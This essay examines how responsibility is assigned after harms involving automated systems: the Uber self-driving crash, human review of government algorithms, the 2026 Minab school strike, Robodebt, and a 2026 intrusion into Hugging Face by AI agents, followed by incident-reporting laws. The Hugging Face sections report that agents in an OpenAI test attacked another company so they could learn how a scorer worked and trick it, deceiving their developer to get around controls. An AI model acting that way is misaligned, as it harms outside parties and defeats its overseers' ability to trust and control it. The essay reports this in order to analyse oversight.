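Long before that night, Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. A camera recorded the driver, but Uber's staff rarely checked the recordings.

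The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and thought an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing causes, along with Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes the board's chairman calling the failures of the software and the driver "symptoms of a deeper problem".

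The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the criminal case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. That county's attorney replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). Jones Day (2019), a law firm, notes that her office gave no further reasons. The decision not to pursue Uber removed the conflict, so the case went back to the first county. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona law journal article.

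Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years of supervised probation. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone and she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff. They also argued that with only one employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

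The driver was only partly a crumple zone, since she could have looked up. But the NTSB calls long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber could have foreseen that some driver would stop paying attention, even if it couldn't know which one or when, and it had cut the crew from two people to one. Uber did face consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family, the governor barred it from testing in Arizona, and the NTSB examined its conduct in detail. But nobody from Uber had to defend the one-person crew in criminal court, where the prosecutor described the driver's job as a given rather than as something Uber had designed.

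### Why human review often fails

Many governments have staff oversee algorithms, a job rather like Vasquez's. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that rely on this oversight. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some insist that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on judges' discretion when it let them see COMPAS scores on condition that the scores did not determine the sentence.

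All of these policies assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green finds little evidence that they can. People often defer to bad advice and overrule good advice, and explanations of how the algorithm reached its answer don't reliably help them tell the two apart.

Reviewing a fairly accurate system is hard because the reviewer helps only if they almost never overturn a correct decision. Suppose an algorithm handles 10,000 benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every case, catches 30 of the errors, and mistakenly overturns 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions. That adds 99 new errors, so the total rises from 100 to 169.

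Later studies mostly support Green. In the bail research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people alone were more accurate than the system, presumably because they knew when to ignore it.

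Heavy workloads further weaken human oversight. Hindi (2025) quotes Green in *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* as saying that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through. Yet Spatola (2026) points out in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

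A company that says "a human makes the final decision" is claiming roughly the opposite of autonomy, but the two claims can have the same effect on accountability. Green argues that human oversight policies give agencies false confidence in faulty algorithms and help agencies and their suppliers avoid accountability. The supplier can say that it only gives advice, and the agency can say that an official approved each case. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of human review works, and get public approval before using the algorithm.

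This is a strong case against routine sign-offs but a weaker one against appeals. A claimant who appeals can bring facts the algorithm never had, and a reviewer looking at one disputed file is more likely to catch an error than one working through thousands of files that are nearly all correct.

### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Reports put the death toll at 150 to 180, most of them children.

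Many people suspected AI. The US military was planning strikes with the Maven Smart System, which was made by the data company Palantir and included Anthropic's Claude. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said Maven combined radar, satellite and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield, found the unit best placed to hit each target, and proposed ways to do it. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to ask how far the military had relied on AI. GZERO Media observes that AI now attracts this kind of attention even without evidence that anyone used it.

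Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported a different explanation. Former military officials and others told him the site had probably been on a target list that analysts compiled over decades, and that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt it. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the note never reached the planners because the computer systems involved weren't connected.

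The people in charge have said little about what the software did. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said in March that "we're still investigating". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that his office referred questions about AI to US Central Command, which declined to comment. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" but insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

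The suppliers have been careful too. During the fighting, Palantir's technology chief predicted in an interview, which Democracy Now! replayed, that people would remember the campaign as the first large-scale combat operation "really driven" by such technology. But Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault for the strike on the school (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

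All of these statements may be true, but "a human decided" explains very little unless we know what that person saw and how long they had. Palantir's system reportedly helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 20 reviewers had split 1,000 targets over one 12-hour shift, they would have had about 14 minutes for each. Even an hour per target wouldn't have helped much if the 2019 note wasn't in the file. A reviewer without that note is like the operators at Three Mile Island, who had no gauge for what they most needed to know.

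In the Tempe case, the human was named and went to court. In the Minab case, officials and suppliers refer to a human without saying who, and no individual has had to explain the decision in public.

Longreads (2026) summarises an essay by Kevin Baker, who argues that asking whether Claude chose the school obscures the real problem. He says people decided to shorten the steps between detecting a target and destroying it, which left ample room for error. Reporting on the Pentagon's unreleased review seems to support him. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline mentions only AI, although overreliance was also a human failing because someone had to decide how much to rely on the software.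 A reader who sees only the headline has no reason to ask who was responsible for the staffing cuts.

In May the head of Central Command said that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers complained that the investigating officer, whom the Pentagon has not named, had submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had kept it, Egypt Independent reports. In July, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

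AI's role remains unclear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeats a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Albergotti's sources traced the target to the old list, but both accounts could be right if Maven was drawing on that list.

Publishing the review might not settle the matter. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson says of other strikes that there is "no way of knowing" whether they involved AI. If the military didn't record what Maven recommended at Minab and who accepted it, Congress can't recover that information later through questioning.

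### Robodebt and the Hugging Face reports

Outside investigators also have to choose where to look. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that the way companies and governments frame the causes of AI harms affects which remedies people pursue. They are mainly worried about blame falling on individual users, but the same reasoning applies to investigations. Investigators who attribute a harm to the model will tend to study transcripts and test results, while those who attribute it to the organisation will ask for permissions, staffing plans, warnings and logs.

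Australia held an inquiry of the second kind into the Robodebt scheme. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated system to claim back welfare payments. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gave her an income of $1,000 every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits, although she had reported everything correctly. Unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before, the government treated her as owing a debt. It unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

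The nickname "Robodebt" makes it sound as if a robot was responsible, but the royal commission's July 2023 report examined what people had done. The commission, led by former judge Catherine Holmes, could compel people to testify and hand over documents. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the averaging plan didn't fit the law. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. It found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible, had done "nothing of substance" when she learned of the legal problem. It also referred several people for possible civil or criminal action in a sealed chapter.

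The commission began more than two years after the scheme had ended, and only after a change of government. It still identified a sequence of named people and the warnings each had received, and it hardly needed to examine the software to do so.

The August 2026 reports on the Hugging Face intrusion differed in scope. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The two organizations received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and spoke to OpenAI staff. Their 91-page analysis is mostly about how the agents behaved and cooperated. METR called the access an "excellent precedent", and few companies have let outsiders see so much.

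However, OpenAI's staff had received several warnings and decided how to respond to them before that week began. To learn about those decisions, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own 37-page report, which names none of the people involved.

Forlini also points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents. The test's designers supply standard prompts, but companies can customise them, and OpenAI didn't respond to a question about this. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, an explicit ban on misreporting greatly reduced cheating, so it would be useful to know whether OpenAI's prompt contained anything similar.

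OpenAI set the limits of the only outside inquiry into its own conduct, including the dates it covered, whereas Robodebt's ministers couldn't choose which week Holmes would examine. Nothing suggests that OpenAI picked the dates to protect its managers. The week includes the attack, and anyone curious about the agents would have started there.

### What companies have to report

A week after OpenAI's announcement, Toner (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that no policy then in force would have required the company to tell the public, or even a government agency, about the hack. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks that rules which apply when a company releases a model don't cover what it does with unreleased ones.

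California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some internal use. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they govern themselves and manage the risks of using their own models. They must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but that term mainly means deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could have argued that breaking into one company didn't. The state's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A company could provide all four without saying who approved the test or saw the warnings.

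New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companies to publish frameworks and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A fast report helps officials limit the damage. After three days, though, a company will often know what its model did but not yet why its staff let it continue. The deadline also does little if the company takes more than a week to notice the incident, as OpenAI did in July.

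An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor can ask to see the approvals, alerts and permissions that a short incident report leaves out. But if auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework will pass.

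The White House has obtained voluntary commitments that also concern organisations more than models. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

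Outside evaluators get their most direct access from the companies themselves. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will each work within an agreed scope. These evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

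These groups are known mostly for studying models, so they will probably focus mainly on model behaviour unless someone asks for more. Employee-like access could let METR see how Anthropic's managers respond to a warning, but an agreed scope might not, as the August reports on Hugging Face showed. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners inside large banks, an idea Toner had recommended in July. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR is there by invitation and can only publish what it finds.

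### Why the model still needs testing

Investigators should still examine the models. Robodebt's software followed one rule, and once the commission knew it, there was little else to learn from the software. Nobody can read a language model's rules in that way. OpenAI's files might show exactly who restarted the tests and what they knew, but not whether the same model would attack another company if given a different task.

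Studying the transcripts also corrected news reports that had described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents already had a way to get the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. A developer who believed the news reports might guard the answers more closely, which wouldn't address the agents' reason for deceiving the scorer.

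Toner says that even the best scientists and engineers don't know how to prevent such behaviour. She suggests that companies run their current pre-release tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best models they have internally. The results would give outsiders information they couldn't get from a staffing chart. For example, when Anthropic reran its own incidents, the results overturned what it had concluded from reading the records.

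A test result can't settle whether a manager should have accepted a known risk. If a model does something harmful in 30% of simulated runs, someone still has to decide whether to give it network access, and an oversight body can ask that person to explain the decision.

In Tempe, NTSB investigators learned from the car's data how the software had failed. The data could not have explained why there was only one person in the car, so they also examined how Uber had staffed and supervised its tests. NTSB reports can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which may make companies more willing to talk to investigators.
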